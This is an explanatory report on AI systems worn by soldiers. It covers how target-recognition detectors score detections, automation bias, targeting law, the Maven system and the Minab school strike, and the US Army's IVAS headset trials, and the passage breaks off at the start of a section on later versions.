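# AI worn by soldiers: risks, doctrine and command responsibility

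## What soldiers wear, and the rules they fight under

A worn system is a set of sensors, a computer and a display or sight that one soldier carries on the head, chest or wrist, or on the rifle. Infantry have carried such electronics for decades, but software that interprets the sensor data is newer. Engineers train a machine-learning model on large numbers of labelled images, and the model turns a live camera feed into inferences such as "armed person" or "truck", any of which may be wrong. Armies call it aided target recognition when the software detects or classifies possible targets and a person decides whether to fire.

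Much of the AI that armies already use works far from the soldier. In a platform system, the sensors sit on a drone, aircraft, satellite or vehicle, and the output goes to analysts or a headquarters. ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the collection and analysis of information about an enemy or area) usually works this way, and the US military's Maven is the best-known example. Military Times' *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (2026) reports that the processing happens on servers miles from the fighting and troops get the results by radio or tablet. A worn system brings the processing and results to the soldier. This can remove the analysts and headquarters staff in between, so the person who sees the system's inference may be the one who shoots a few seconds later.

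### The devices

Little of this has reached ordinary units. War on the Rocks' *Tracing the Future Soldier's Tech Stack* (2026) reviewed the US Army's fielded programmes and projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It found existing capabilities "relatively modest": night vision, sensors that track a soldier's health, and freeze-dried plasma. The next generation of headsets was still to come.

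Night-vision goggles help show how AI differs from ordinary electronics. According to the maker's product page, L3Harris' *Enhanced Night Vision Goggle–Binocular (ENVG-B)*, more than 10,000 US soldiers now have a goggle that amplifies faint light, adds a thermal image and displays information so they don't have to look down at maps and radios. Map symbols in the eyepiece are already an overlay, meaning text, symbols or images that a display adds to the wearer's view. But the goggle shows a warm shape and leaves the soldier to work out what it is. An AI headset would add a target cue, an overlay such as a box or arrow that draws the eye to a possible target. This difference matters most when the device fails, because a wrong label looks as crisp as a right one, while a bad thermal image is visibly bad.

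The US Army has wanted such cues for a long time. Breaking Defense (2018) reported that soldiers were testing goggles that could spot a tank automatically, then warn the squad or send the target data to a distant missile battery. The successors to those goggles are prototypes. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the startup Rivet has delivered its first 70 to the Army, while its competitor Anduril has built a headset closer to the older design. A headset can also display what other devices detect. The U.S. Army's *The C5ISR Center uses AI, ML to transform countermine operations* describes an exercise at Fort Belvoir in which soldiers scanned an area with a four-legged robot, a handheld mine detector and a small drone, and used a headset and tablet software to display what these found.

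US soldiers wear Nett Warrior on the chest. It is essentially a smartphone that shows a map, the positions of friendly troops and messages, none of which requires AI. The AI is in other systems that send information to the device. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes desert trials in which a drone launched itself, flew to the area of interest, searched it and sent detected targets to the soldier's device with no further human input. One squad leader liked being able to choose which detection to nominate for attack. The system was experimental, and the programme's lead said in the same account that aided target recognition "has not yet been fielded".

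The newest place for a soldier's screen is the forearm. Smack Technologies, a Californian startup, is developing Alpha, a flexible forearm screen that would show enemy positions and suggest courses of action. Andy Markoff, the chief executive and a former Marine Raider, told Military Times that eyewear fogs up in the jungle and that the hard part is making the model work with "little to no connectivity". Smack's answer is to encode the commander's intent beforehand, meaning the goal, the priorities of the wider theatre and the limits agreed with neighbouring units. This resembles mission command, the doctrine that commanders state the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it, except that software would now make some of the decisions. Markoff says the AI is not there to make decisions. That may be true, but a short list of options has already left others out. Smack had worked on Alpha for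 about four months by September 2026 and hoped to have a working prototype within a year. The obvious drawback of a forearm screen compared with glasses is that the soldier must look away from the street to read it. A less obvious benefit is that it cannot lay a box over a person in the soldier's view.

Of the AI equipment soldiers wear or carry, the smart rifle sight is the most directly involved in firing. Its rangefinder, thermal camera and ballistic calculator are ordinary electronics. The AI picks out a person or drone in the image and tracks it so that the sight can calculate when a round would hit.

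Body sensors mainly take measurements. Some record things like the wearer's heart rate, while FW-MAG's *The Dismounted Soldier of the Future* reports on a wearable drone detector. AI is involved when software draws a conclusion from the readings, such as whom to treat first after an attack with many casualties. Armada International's *Wearable AI* links this use to a DARPA research programme. These devices rarely affect the decision to fire, and they matter less here than the displays and sights.

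### One detection, step by step

Suppose a soldier is standing at a street corner at dusk. A man 150 metres away is walking along a wall, carrying something long. The headset's camera records a frame, but distance and poor light have removed detail that no later step can restore.

The frame goes to a detector. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a US Army study, gives the "You Only Look Once" (YOLO) family as a widely used example. The clearest account of how these models work comes from civil aviation: Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, used two YOLO models to find runways. In a single pass the model proposes rectangles, each with

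- the coordinates of two opposite corners,
- an objectness score between 0 and 1, for whether the rectangle contains any object at all,
- a probability for every class on the model's list.

The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class probability. If the rectangle around the man has an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6 for "armed person", the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The model might assign most of the remaining probability to "unarmed person". It can label a shovel or a tripod only as one of the classes that the developers thought to include.

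One image can yield thousands of rectangles, many of them around the same object. The software measures how much two rectangles overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a set limit, the software deletes the rectangle with the lower score. This usually removes a duplicate, but it can also remove the rectangle around a man standing half behind another, because the two men's rectangles overlap much as duplicates would.

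The software then drops any detection that scores below a threshold. Models differ in which score they compare with the threshold, but in each case somebody has to choose the number. The man with the long object gets a box at 0.5 but not at 0.6. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, note that this step filters out most of what a detector predicts, and they offer a statistical method for setting the threshold. Ordinary practice is cruder. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites earlier work showing that common evaluations fix the threshold at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5.

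Whatever survives becomes an overlay, typically an opaque coloured box. The soldier glances at the box and at the man, then decides based on the box and everything else the soldier knows, including how the man moves, what the squad leader said about this street, and what the orders allow.

The wearer does not see the boxes that the software deleted, so an unmarked doorway may mean that the model found nothing there, or that it found an armed person with a score of 0.49. The remaining boxes usually do not show their scores, so a detection at 0.51 looks the same as one at 0.98. They also omit the second-best label, "unarmed person".

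Printing the confidence score beside the box would help only partly. If a model is well calibrated, eight in ten of the detections it scores at 0.8 are correct. Modern neural networks are often not that well calibrated, and Zouzou and colleagues warn that a detector's score can overstate or understate the real uncertainty. Designers can still show the score. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* tested map displays that gave the probability of a target's identity. Users understood the situation best when a label showed the figure permanently, so that they did not have to hover over a dot to see it. The sample was small, and reading a map at a pause in a simulation is very different from looking down a street under fire.

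### Errors of the model and errors of the wearer

A false alarm is a box drawn around something that is not a target, such as a shovel mistaken for a rifle. A miss is a target that gets no box, such as a gunman behind a hedge. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses, because it removes some correct boxes along with the wrong ones. In a simulation of computer-security alerts, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 gave fewer false alarms and many more misses. The size of the trade-off will differ for AI worn by soldiers, but no threshold eliminates both errors unless the model separates targets from everything else perfectly.

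False alarms also make up a larger share of detections where targets are rare, as they usually are on a street with civilians. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people are armed fighters. A model that marks 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 5% of everyone else will put boxes on 9 fighters and about 50 civilians. Its recall, the share of real targets it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 9 out of 59, or roughly 15%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 90% recall, although a soldier using the system needs to know its precision.

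The wearer can also err through automation bias, which means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a soldier can clearly see that a man is holding a shovel, but treats him as armed because the headset still displays the box. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that this is why just placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Relying on a machine can still be right, and Kahn gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely. But the navy knows a great deal about how that computer performs on a catapult, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how a headset's detector will perform in a particular town, in a particular week's weather,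 against people who want to fool it.

Attentional tunnelling is a different failure, and it can happen even when the box marks the right man. The soldier fixes on him and does not notice a second man step out of a doorway in plain view. A similar but milder problem appeared in tests of ATLAS, an Army targeting aid that soldiers do not wear. *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities* (Snyder, 2021) reports that the software sent soldiers pictures of possible targets, and choosing a picture swung their sensor view to that spot. They then easily lost track of where they had been searching. The engineers added a function that returned the view to its earlier position, but no such function exists for a soldier's own head and eyes.

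### The duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies equally to soldiers with and without headsets. Its main text on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, a basic duty called distinction that the United States accepts as binding although it has not ratified the treaty. They may direct attacks only at fighters, military objects, and civilians for as long as those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. They may not attack anyone who is surrendering or whom wounds have put out of action.

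The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, so a patrol under fire is required to check less than a team that has watched a house all afternoon. A thermal view or a drone's camera feed in a worn system may make new checks feasible, but soldiers may also be tempted to treat the system's output as a substitute for checking.

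The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about whether they are one. How much doubt is enough remains contested. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said the rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after the available information has been assessed. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, US forces have also been instructed since 2023 to presume that people are civilians unless the information at hand indicates otherwise. The score of 0.54 for the man by the wall fairly expressed doubt, but because it passed the threshold, he was marked with the same solid box that a near-certain score would have produced.

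Orders turn these duties into rules a soldier can apply. Positive identification is the degree of certainty that orders require before soldiers may attack a person or object. Rules cards that US troops carried in Iraq in 2003 defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. A soldier who sees the man shoulder a rifle and aim at the patrol has that certainty, but one who has seen only a box around a distant figure with a long object would struggle to claim it.

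Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for crimes by subordinates that the commander failed to prevent or punish. It is separate from the guilt of the subordinate who committed the crime, and from a commander's liability for giving an unlawful order.

### Why "military AI" is too broad a term

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to debates about military AI in general, because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. A biased personnel tool and a drone that picks its own target both deserve scrutiny, for example, but of different kinds. The paper sorts systems by function. Decision support includes software that processes intelligence, such as Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and other data, and software that nominates targets. AI in weapons ranges from guiding a munition over its last stretch,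 after the operator's link has failed, to controlling a whole engagement or a swarm. Other systems are used further from combat, in logistics, mission support, the development of tactics and routine administration.

Worn systems do not fit neatly into one of these groups. A target cue is decision support, but it goes to the person with the rifle instead of an analyst. A sight that helps to time the shot is partly decision support and partly weapon. Terrill reports that Rivet's chief executive wants a soldier to command an AI agent that commands robots and drones. The same pair of glasses would then show the soldier advice and let the soldier direct machines. An army could have good test results for the navigation software in those glasses, weak ones for the target cues and none for the agent.

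## AI targeting from drones and satellites: the Maven system as a comparison

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video automatically. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, reports that the project went from training algorithms to live use in under a year. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is now the US military's core software for turning intelligence into proposed targets. US forces have used it heavily in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Much of the public information about that use is second-hand, but there is no comparable information about any headset.

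### How a detection becomes a proposed target

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one shared picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* attributes this description to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Computer vision helps pick out possible targets in the imagery, and staff can then move a detection into a queue of proposals for commanders to consider. KTVZ quotes Stanley as saying that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven also works out which friendly unit is best placed to strike, and drafts courses of action that include the direction of attack and the munition. The language model Claude works alongside Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, according to The New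 York Times (2026).

Maven's target proposals can come from the military's intelligence databases as well as from image detection. People fill in these databases and are supposed to keep them current. A building may be proposed because a detector found a missile launcher beside it last night, or because an analyst made an entry ten years ago. Checking the detection means looking at the image again, while checking the old entry means finding out whether it is still true.

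Analysts review the proposals and commanders approve or reject them. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In a video statement that Newswav quotes, Cooper said humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Maven greatly reduces the number of people needed for targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and twenty people, performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those staff were presumably not checking targets, but some were in a position to notice a mistake.

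According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg published these figures in 2024, and the models have had more than two years to improve.

The military used the system on a much larger scale during the war. According to The Decoder, it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That averages one every 86 seconds, but this is not the time anyone spent on each target, because staff can prepare targets long before a war and many people work in parallel. *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran* (2026) relays NBC reporting that the two countries were still exchanging strikes nearly every day in November.

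### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, and Iranian state media reported 182. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) calls the strike the deadliest reported in the war.

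The missiles were almost certainly American. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, the UN mission attributed it to the United States, and the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry reportedly did the same. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the US military has not formally accepted responsibility.

It is also fairly clear that people caused the error, by making a false database entry and failing to correct it. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said Central Command used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's database still listed the school as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for a decade. No published account describes a vision model mislabelling the school as a barracks.

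The US military had several chances to discover that its record of the Minab school site was out of date. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the record. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had written a note about changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the one the planners used. The targeting platform also carried alerts about old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that, for "expediency", staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The military's specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff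 cuts.

How much the AI mattered remains disputed. Bloomberg's sources said Maven included the mislabelled site among the targets it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises that reporting. Crust News, a partisan outlet, relays a further Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators, who have nearly finished their work, blame flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI. Semafor's sources blame people rather than the AI.

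These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Staff can enter bad data, Maven can turn it into a recommendation, and other staff can then trust the data more because it came from Maven. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures without creating the faulty intelligence. Outdated data can also lead to deadly mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners picked the wrong building and checked it against databases that lacked the embassy's current address.

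The claim that AI contributed at Minab is credible, but nobody has publicly shown it to be true. It relies on anonymous sources, and the investigation that could confirm it still appears to be unpublished. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but AI could still have contributed, because a human can approve a bad recommendation. Better evidence would be a log showing what Maven displayed, who dismissed the alerts, and whether reviewers examined its recommendations less closely than targets from other sources.

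The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind can already flag old data and prompt a fresh check, and that if planners did not set them up to do so, that would itself breach the duty of precaution. According to CNN's sources, however, there were alerts and people overrode them.

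Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which retells another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. These changes should help when nobody has noticed that a record is old, but they will help much less when a planner sees the warning and carries on.

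### What Congress heard

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their central warning that human approval may not amount to control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene. This is a plausible interpretation of the Minab strike, but the witnesses were outside experts, and their warning is not new evidence about how the strike happened.

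Three House members introduced a bill in July that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That requirement might not have saved the school, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's database was a non-AI source and it was wrong. A useful second source has to be independent of the first, whether or not either involves AI.

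### Platform and worn systems compared

The table describes typical cases. A drone crew hunting a moving vehicle has much less time than a team planning a strike on a building, and a soldier on watch at night may have plenty.

| | Platform system, such as Maven | Worn system |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the inference | Analysts and commanders | The soldier who may fire |
| Who can question it | Several people with different jobs | The wearer, and perhaps a squad leader |
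| Time to decide | Minutes to days | Often seconds |
| Sensor's view | From above, usually steady | From eye or rifle height, moving with the soldier |
| Computing and connection | Large servers that depend on links to sensors and databases | A small battery-powered computer that may lose its link |
| What is recorded | Target files, messages and approvals | Whatever the device is set to save |
| Danger to the person deciding | Usually low | Often high |

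The most important difference is that an analyst in a headquarters can check an AI inference against more sources than a soldier wearing the system can. The analyst can leave the inference on the screen, open last month's satellite image, check the date on the database entry and telephone someone who knows the area. If the target is a building, there is time for these checks because it will still be there the next day.

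An overlay doesn't give the soldier this separation, because the box appears on the man and the soldier sees both at once. The box also doesn't show its source or age. The soldier can still judge the man by looking at him, but the box has already drawn the soldier's eye and suggested what the man is. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, people identified a target before receiving advice from an algorithm or an analyst, whereas a headset gives the advice first. A designer could delay the box until the soldier had looked, but the device would then lose much of the speed that makes it attractive.

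A headquarters that delays for an hour may lose a target, but a soldier facing a man with a rifle may die after delaying for two seconds. The duty of precaution allows for that pressure, but an incorrect target box does more harm when the soldier has no time to check it.

Fear can also make people reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. Kreps writes instead that Aegis misidentified the aircraft, but adds that investigators found it had performed as designed and that operators had misread ambiguous signals. Both put much of the blame on people making decisions under stress. Although the crew worked in a ship's control room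 rather than with headsets, they believed, like infantry soldiers, that a wrong decision to wait could kill them.

A drone can circle and keep the same man in view for minutes, which gives the software hundreds of frames, but a helmet camera turns away whenever its wearer looks elsewhere, and its picture blurs when the wearer runs. At street level, a wall or a parked car can also hide most of a person. Views from above have drawbacks too, however, since satellite images show a roof but not what is happening beneath it.

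We can therefore learn little about one kind of system from test results for the other. A model trained to recognise trucks from above may be useless at recognising a man from the front. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Neither Maven's old figure of 60% nor any better figure from a newer version is an estimate of how well a headset would do.

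Computing power limits what designers can do about this. A server can run a large model and compare many images. A worn computer may need a smaller model or have to examine fewer frames, because the soldier has to carry its battery and tolerate its heat. Updates are also harder, since technicians can replace the model on a server once for everyone, while two soldiers in the same squad might be wearing different versions.

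Losing the connection also affects a headquarters and a headset differently. Headquarters staff can tell when they lose their video feed. A headset with its own detector keeps drawing boxes, but the positions it shows for friendly troops may be several minutes old. Unless the display makes this obvious, the wearer will see old and new information in the same symbols.

Kreps argues that commanders cannot diagnose mistakes without reliable logs, and recommends that every AI-assisted recommendation carry its time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence. Reporters could piece together much of the Minab story because the strike had involved a database, a note, a set of alerts and many people. After a shooting on a street corner, the only evidence might be one frightened witness and a headset. If the headset had saved only its camera feed, investigators would see the man but not the box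 the software had drawn around him. They would need the picture as the soldier saw it, the scores, and the detections that the software had deleted.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Minab shows that a headquarters does not always use its advantages. The target was a building that could not move, and many people could have questioned it. The staff were not under fire from the school, yet they did not make the check that would have mattered. CSET notes that organisations may make hasty or under-resourced decisions because they misunderstand what their AI can do.

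More reviewers help only if they look at different things. Suppose three people each catch 70% of bad targets and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they let through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, of bad targets. If all three rely on the same ten-year-old entry, they will all miss the same school and approve the target.

A soldier can also know things that a drone operator, watching through a camera several kilometres up, does not. The UN mission said the school was "clearly identifiable", and someone standing at its gate could have heard the children. On a patrol, a soldier can see a man's hands and face, shout to him, or step behind a wall and watch what he does next. A worn system that helped soldiers see better in the dark might therefore prevent some wrongful shootings, even if its target cues caused others.

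The two kinds of system are also merging. In the mine-clearing exercise at Fort Belvoir, a headset displayed what a robot and a small drone had found, and a headset could display people detected by a drone in the same way. Suppose a drone detects a man behind a house, and 20 seconds later a soldier's headset marks that spot with a box. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the man could be 28 metres away, and a different man might be standing there. The soldier might see only a box on the wall of the house and be unable to see who is behind it.

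This arrangement could combine the weaknesses of both systems. The soldier would depend on a distant sensor, as a headquarters does, but would have only seconds to decide and nobody to ask. Kreps warns more generally that AI can shift decisions down to operators who act on its prompts. The display could partly address the problem by drawing remote detections differently from those of the soldier's own camera, showing their age, and removing them once the target could have moved too far. The soldier would still be unable to check whether a man out of sight is armed.

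## The US Army's first mixed-reality headset, 2018 to 2025

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was the US Army's first large attempt to equip infantry soldiers with a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of their surroundings. Microsoft built IVAS from its commercial HoloLens, and the Army planned to issue about 121,500 sets to troops who fight at close range. It bought almost 10,000 and has put them in storage. GAO, the audit office that serves Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Army decided not to issue any of them to units.

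IVAS contained little AI, and most of its problems were unrelated to mistaken AI inferences. Its tests therefore show how a headset can hinder the wearer even without target cues.

### Aims and contracts

The Army wanted one device for fighting, rehearsing and training. In combat it would serve as a night-vision goggle, a map and a radio display. In training it would show virtual enemies and civilians inside a real building.

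Microsoft received a $480 million prototype contract in 2018 (Thubron, *DoD agency warns $22 billion Army/Microsoft HoloLens deal could be waste*). The production contract of March 2021, the source of the widely quoted $22 billion figure, had a ceiling of $21.88 billion over more than ten years (Roque, *US Army receiving early IVAS units, will roll out software upgrades*). Some later accounts wrongly attach the larger sum to the 2018 award. The Army spent far less than the ceiling. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) estimates the programme's cost at $1.8 billion, including development, or roughly $180,000 for every headset produced.

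The Army signed the production contract early. Several weeks later, during the next field trial, it became concerned about hardware and software faults.

### What the soldier wore

The display sat in front of the eyes and carried thermal and low-light cameras. A cable connected it to a computer worn on the body, called the puck. A radio passed data between soldiers in the same company, and three batteries shaped to fit the body powered the set. The software showed maps, messages and mission plans, and a built-in compass helped the wearer navigate.

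By day, the wearer saw the real street through a transparent display that added symbols. At night, the cameras had to supply much of the picture, so any blur or delay in them impaired the soldier's vision. This mattered a great deal because programme officials expected soldiers to use the first version mainly at night.

The headset could also show what the rifle was pointing at. A thermal sight on the weapon sent its image over a short-range wireless link to the headset, which displayed it within the wearer's view. The soldier could then aim without bringing an eye to the sight and could, in principle, shoot round a corner while keeping their head behind the wall. The Army called this function, which needed no AI, rapid target acquisition.

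The use of AI in the headset was mostly still a plan. In an Army account, *IVAS' Campaign of Learning Ensures Development, Production and Fielding Remain on Track*, Shear (2023) says that a link to cloud computing would let squads use machine-learning tools in the field.

### The early trials

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), observed a trial of the second prototype at Fort Pickett, Virginia, in the autumn of 2019. The results were mixed, and most of the good ones came in daylight. Soldiers and marines said they moved faster along a planned route because they no longer had to stop to work out where they were. In a platoon exercise, 49 of them ambushed and attacked a squad playing the enemy. The headset helped them keep formation and find opponents who would otherwise have stayed hidden.

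The headset helped least indoors, at night and in close contact with the enemy, which are hard conditions for any equipment but also the ones an infantry headset is meant for. Its thermal image lagged, which made moving difficult. On a static firing range, soldiers could quickly find and hit targets using the image from the rifle sight. However, the headset sometimes narrowed their view, and the shock of firing could make the screen go blank or freeze temporarily.

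Ordinary infantry and marines generally liked the prototype, but Army Rangers and Special Forces did not think most of its functions improved on their existing thermal, low-light and GPS equipment. They did like its text translation and its tool for identifying persons of interest. These two functions came closest to AI, but the test office published nothing on their accuracy.

The Army then moved from an adapted HoloLens to a tougher military design. In April 2021, a company at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, wore it on a 48-hour mission and took part in direct comparisons with existing equipment. DOT&E left the results out of its public report for fiscal 2021, but some leaked from the restricted edition. Roque, in *US Army soldiers experienced physical side-effects using IVAS, Pentagon report finds*, quotes that edition's finding that soldiers "continue to lack confidence" in their ability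 to carry out the most essential combat functions effectively and safely. Their opinion of the headset had improved, but only to between slightly negative and neutral. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported in January that DOT&E thought IVAS had not yet been shown to work as a "fighting goggle".

### The test of 2022

The most informative test took place at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022, when the Army needed evidence to decide on fielding. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the fiscal 2022 entry by the test office DOT&E, describes the test's design. An infantry company carried out three 72-hour missions, two with IVAS 1.0 and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and by night, with each set of equipment. They shot individually from fixed positions on the first range, moved and fired in pairs on the second, and moved and fired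 as a whole squad on the third.

The company accomplished its missions more successfully with the old equipment than with IVAS. On the range where soldiers fired in pairs, those wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them.

The public entry does not give the number of hits or the times, so an outsider cannot tell whether soldiers hit two fewer targets with IVAS or twenty fewer. It reports no difference for the other two ranges. A single mission with the old equipment is a small basis for comparison, and soldiers knew that equipment far better. Task & Purpose's *The Army's futuristic new goggles actually make soldiers less lethal* suggests that some of the gap may have come from the time needed to learn a new device. A year later, DOT&E said it could not formally determine the effectiveness of IVAS 1.0 because it did not represent the version the Army planned to produce in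 quantity.

Even so, I-don't-know-how-much-worse is still worse, and the result fits the rest of the evidence.

Soldiers preferred their existing equipment to the headset. The faults they named included poor vision in low light, difficulty shooting, limited peripheral vision and an inability to tell friend from foe. The last is especially serious because, although a map symbol can show roughly where friendly troops are, a soldier who cannot recognise the figure in front of him will struggle to make the positive identification his orders require.

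Most of the soldiers also reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain, nausea, dizziness, neck strain or tunnel vision. In October 2022, Stars and Stripes carried a Bloomberg report on a summary of the restricted 79-page test report. According to the summary, more than 80% of the soldiers who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours. If these soldiers were the majority described in the public entry, at least two in five of all wearers felt unwell within three hours of starting a mission that might last three days. Doug Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, said the phrase "physical impairment" overstated the problem, but promised significant improvements in comfort and fit.

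In measuring reliability, the test office counted failures that disabled the whole system separately from failures of a single essential function. Whole-system failures were becoming rarer over the longer run, although the 2022 test went worse than a trial three months earlier. Single-function failures had not become less common across three successive versions. These may be harder for a soldier to deal with, because the headset can keep running without the one function he needs.

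The headset also gave off light. Soldiers had complained about this in 2019, and the test office had told the Army to fix it. In October 2022 the news site Insider reported on an Army document in which a tester said the devices "would have gotten us killed". TechSpot's *Army tester warns that Microsoft Hololens-based AR goggles could get soldiers killed* repeats a claim that the glow was visible from hundreds of metres away. It also cites a Microsoft employee who said that IVAS had failed four of six evaluation events. The glow is well documented, but the distance and the four failures rest on second-hand accounts, and the public test entry does not list the glow among the soldiers' main complaints.

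According to Bloomberg's summary, leaders and soldiers found the latest version of IVAS better for navigating and for coordinating the unit's movements. The company using it therefore had better information about its location but still did worse at its missions.

### The argument over user acceptance

Two months before that test, the Pentagon's inspector general had asked how the Army would know whether soldiers wanted the headset. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) examined 56 survey questions that soldiers answered after the April 2021 trial. The published version redacts the answers but says they were both positive and negative.

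The auditors objected that the Army had collected these opinions without deciding what level of approval would be good enough. Army policy did not require such a threshold. They warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers "may not want to use or use as intended". Programme officials told the auditors that soldiers would not use IVAS unless they loved it.

The auditors made three recommendations:

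- the Army should adopt a policy that requires programmes to define acceptable levels of user approval,
- the IVAS programme should define its own levels before the next field trial,
- the acquisition chief should check that IVAS met them before production.

The Army rejected the first recommendation, saying that its regulations already covered the matter, and accepted the third. It asked the auditors to replace "define" with "explain" in the second, but they refused. By then the deadline in the second recommendation had passed, because the trial had taken place in March, as an Army spokesman confirmed to Army Times (2022).

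The Army replied that the $21.88 billion figure was misleading because it was a ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign buyers. It also argued that fatigue, weather and familiarity with old equipment affect what soldiers say, and that soldiers had initially disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. If the Army required a fixed approval score, it could indeed reject a useful device that takes time to learn.

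But the Army could have set a threshold that allowed for this, for example by measuring approval only after a month of training. Choosing the threshold in advance would have made it harder to treat each disappointing survey as a reason to wait for the next version. The Army had plenty of feedback. Shear reports that by March 2023 more than 1,000 soldiers had contributed nearly 100,000 hours of it.

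User acceptance would be a weaker safeguard for a headset with target recognition. Soldiers notice a headache or a frozen screen, but they may never learn that the software failed to mark a gunman, and they might like a headset that displays wrong identifications as certain. An army would need to measure those errors separately from user acceptance.

### Three versions and a cancellation

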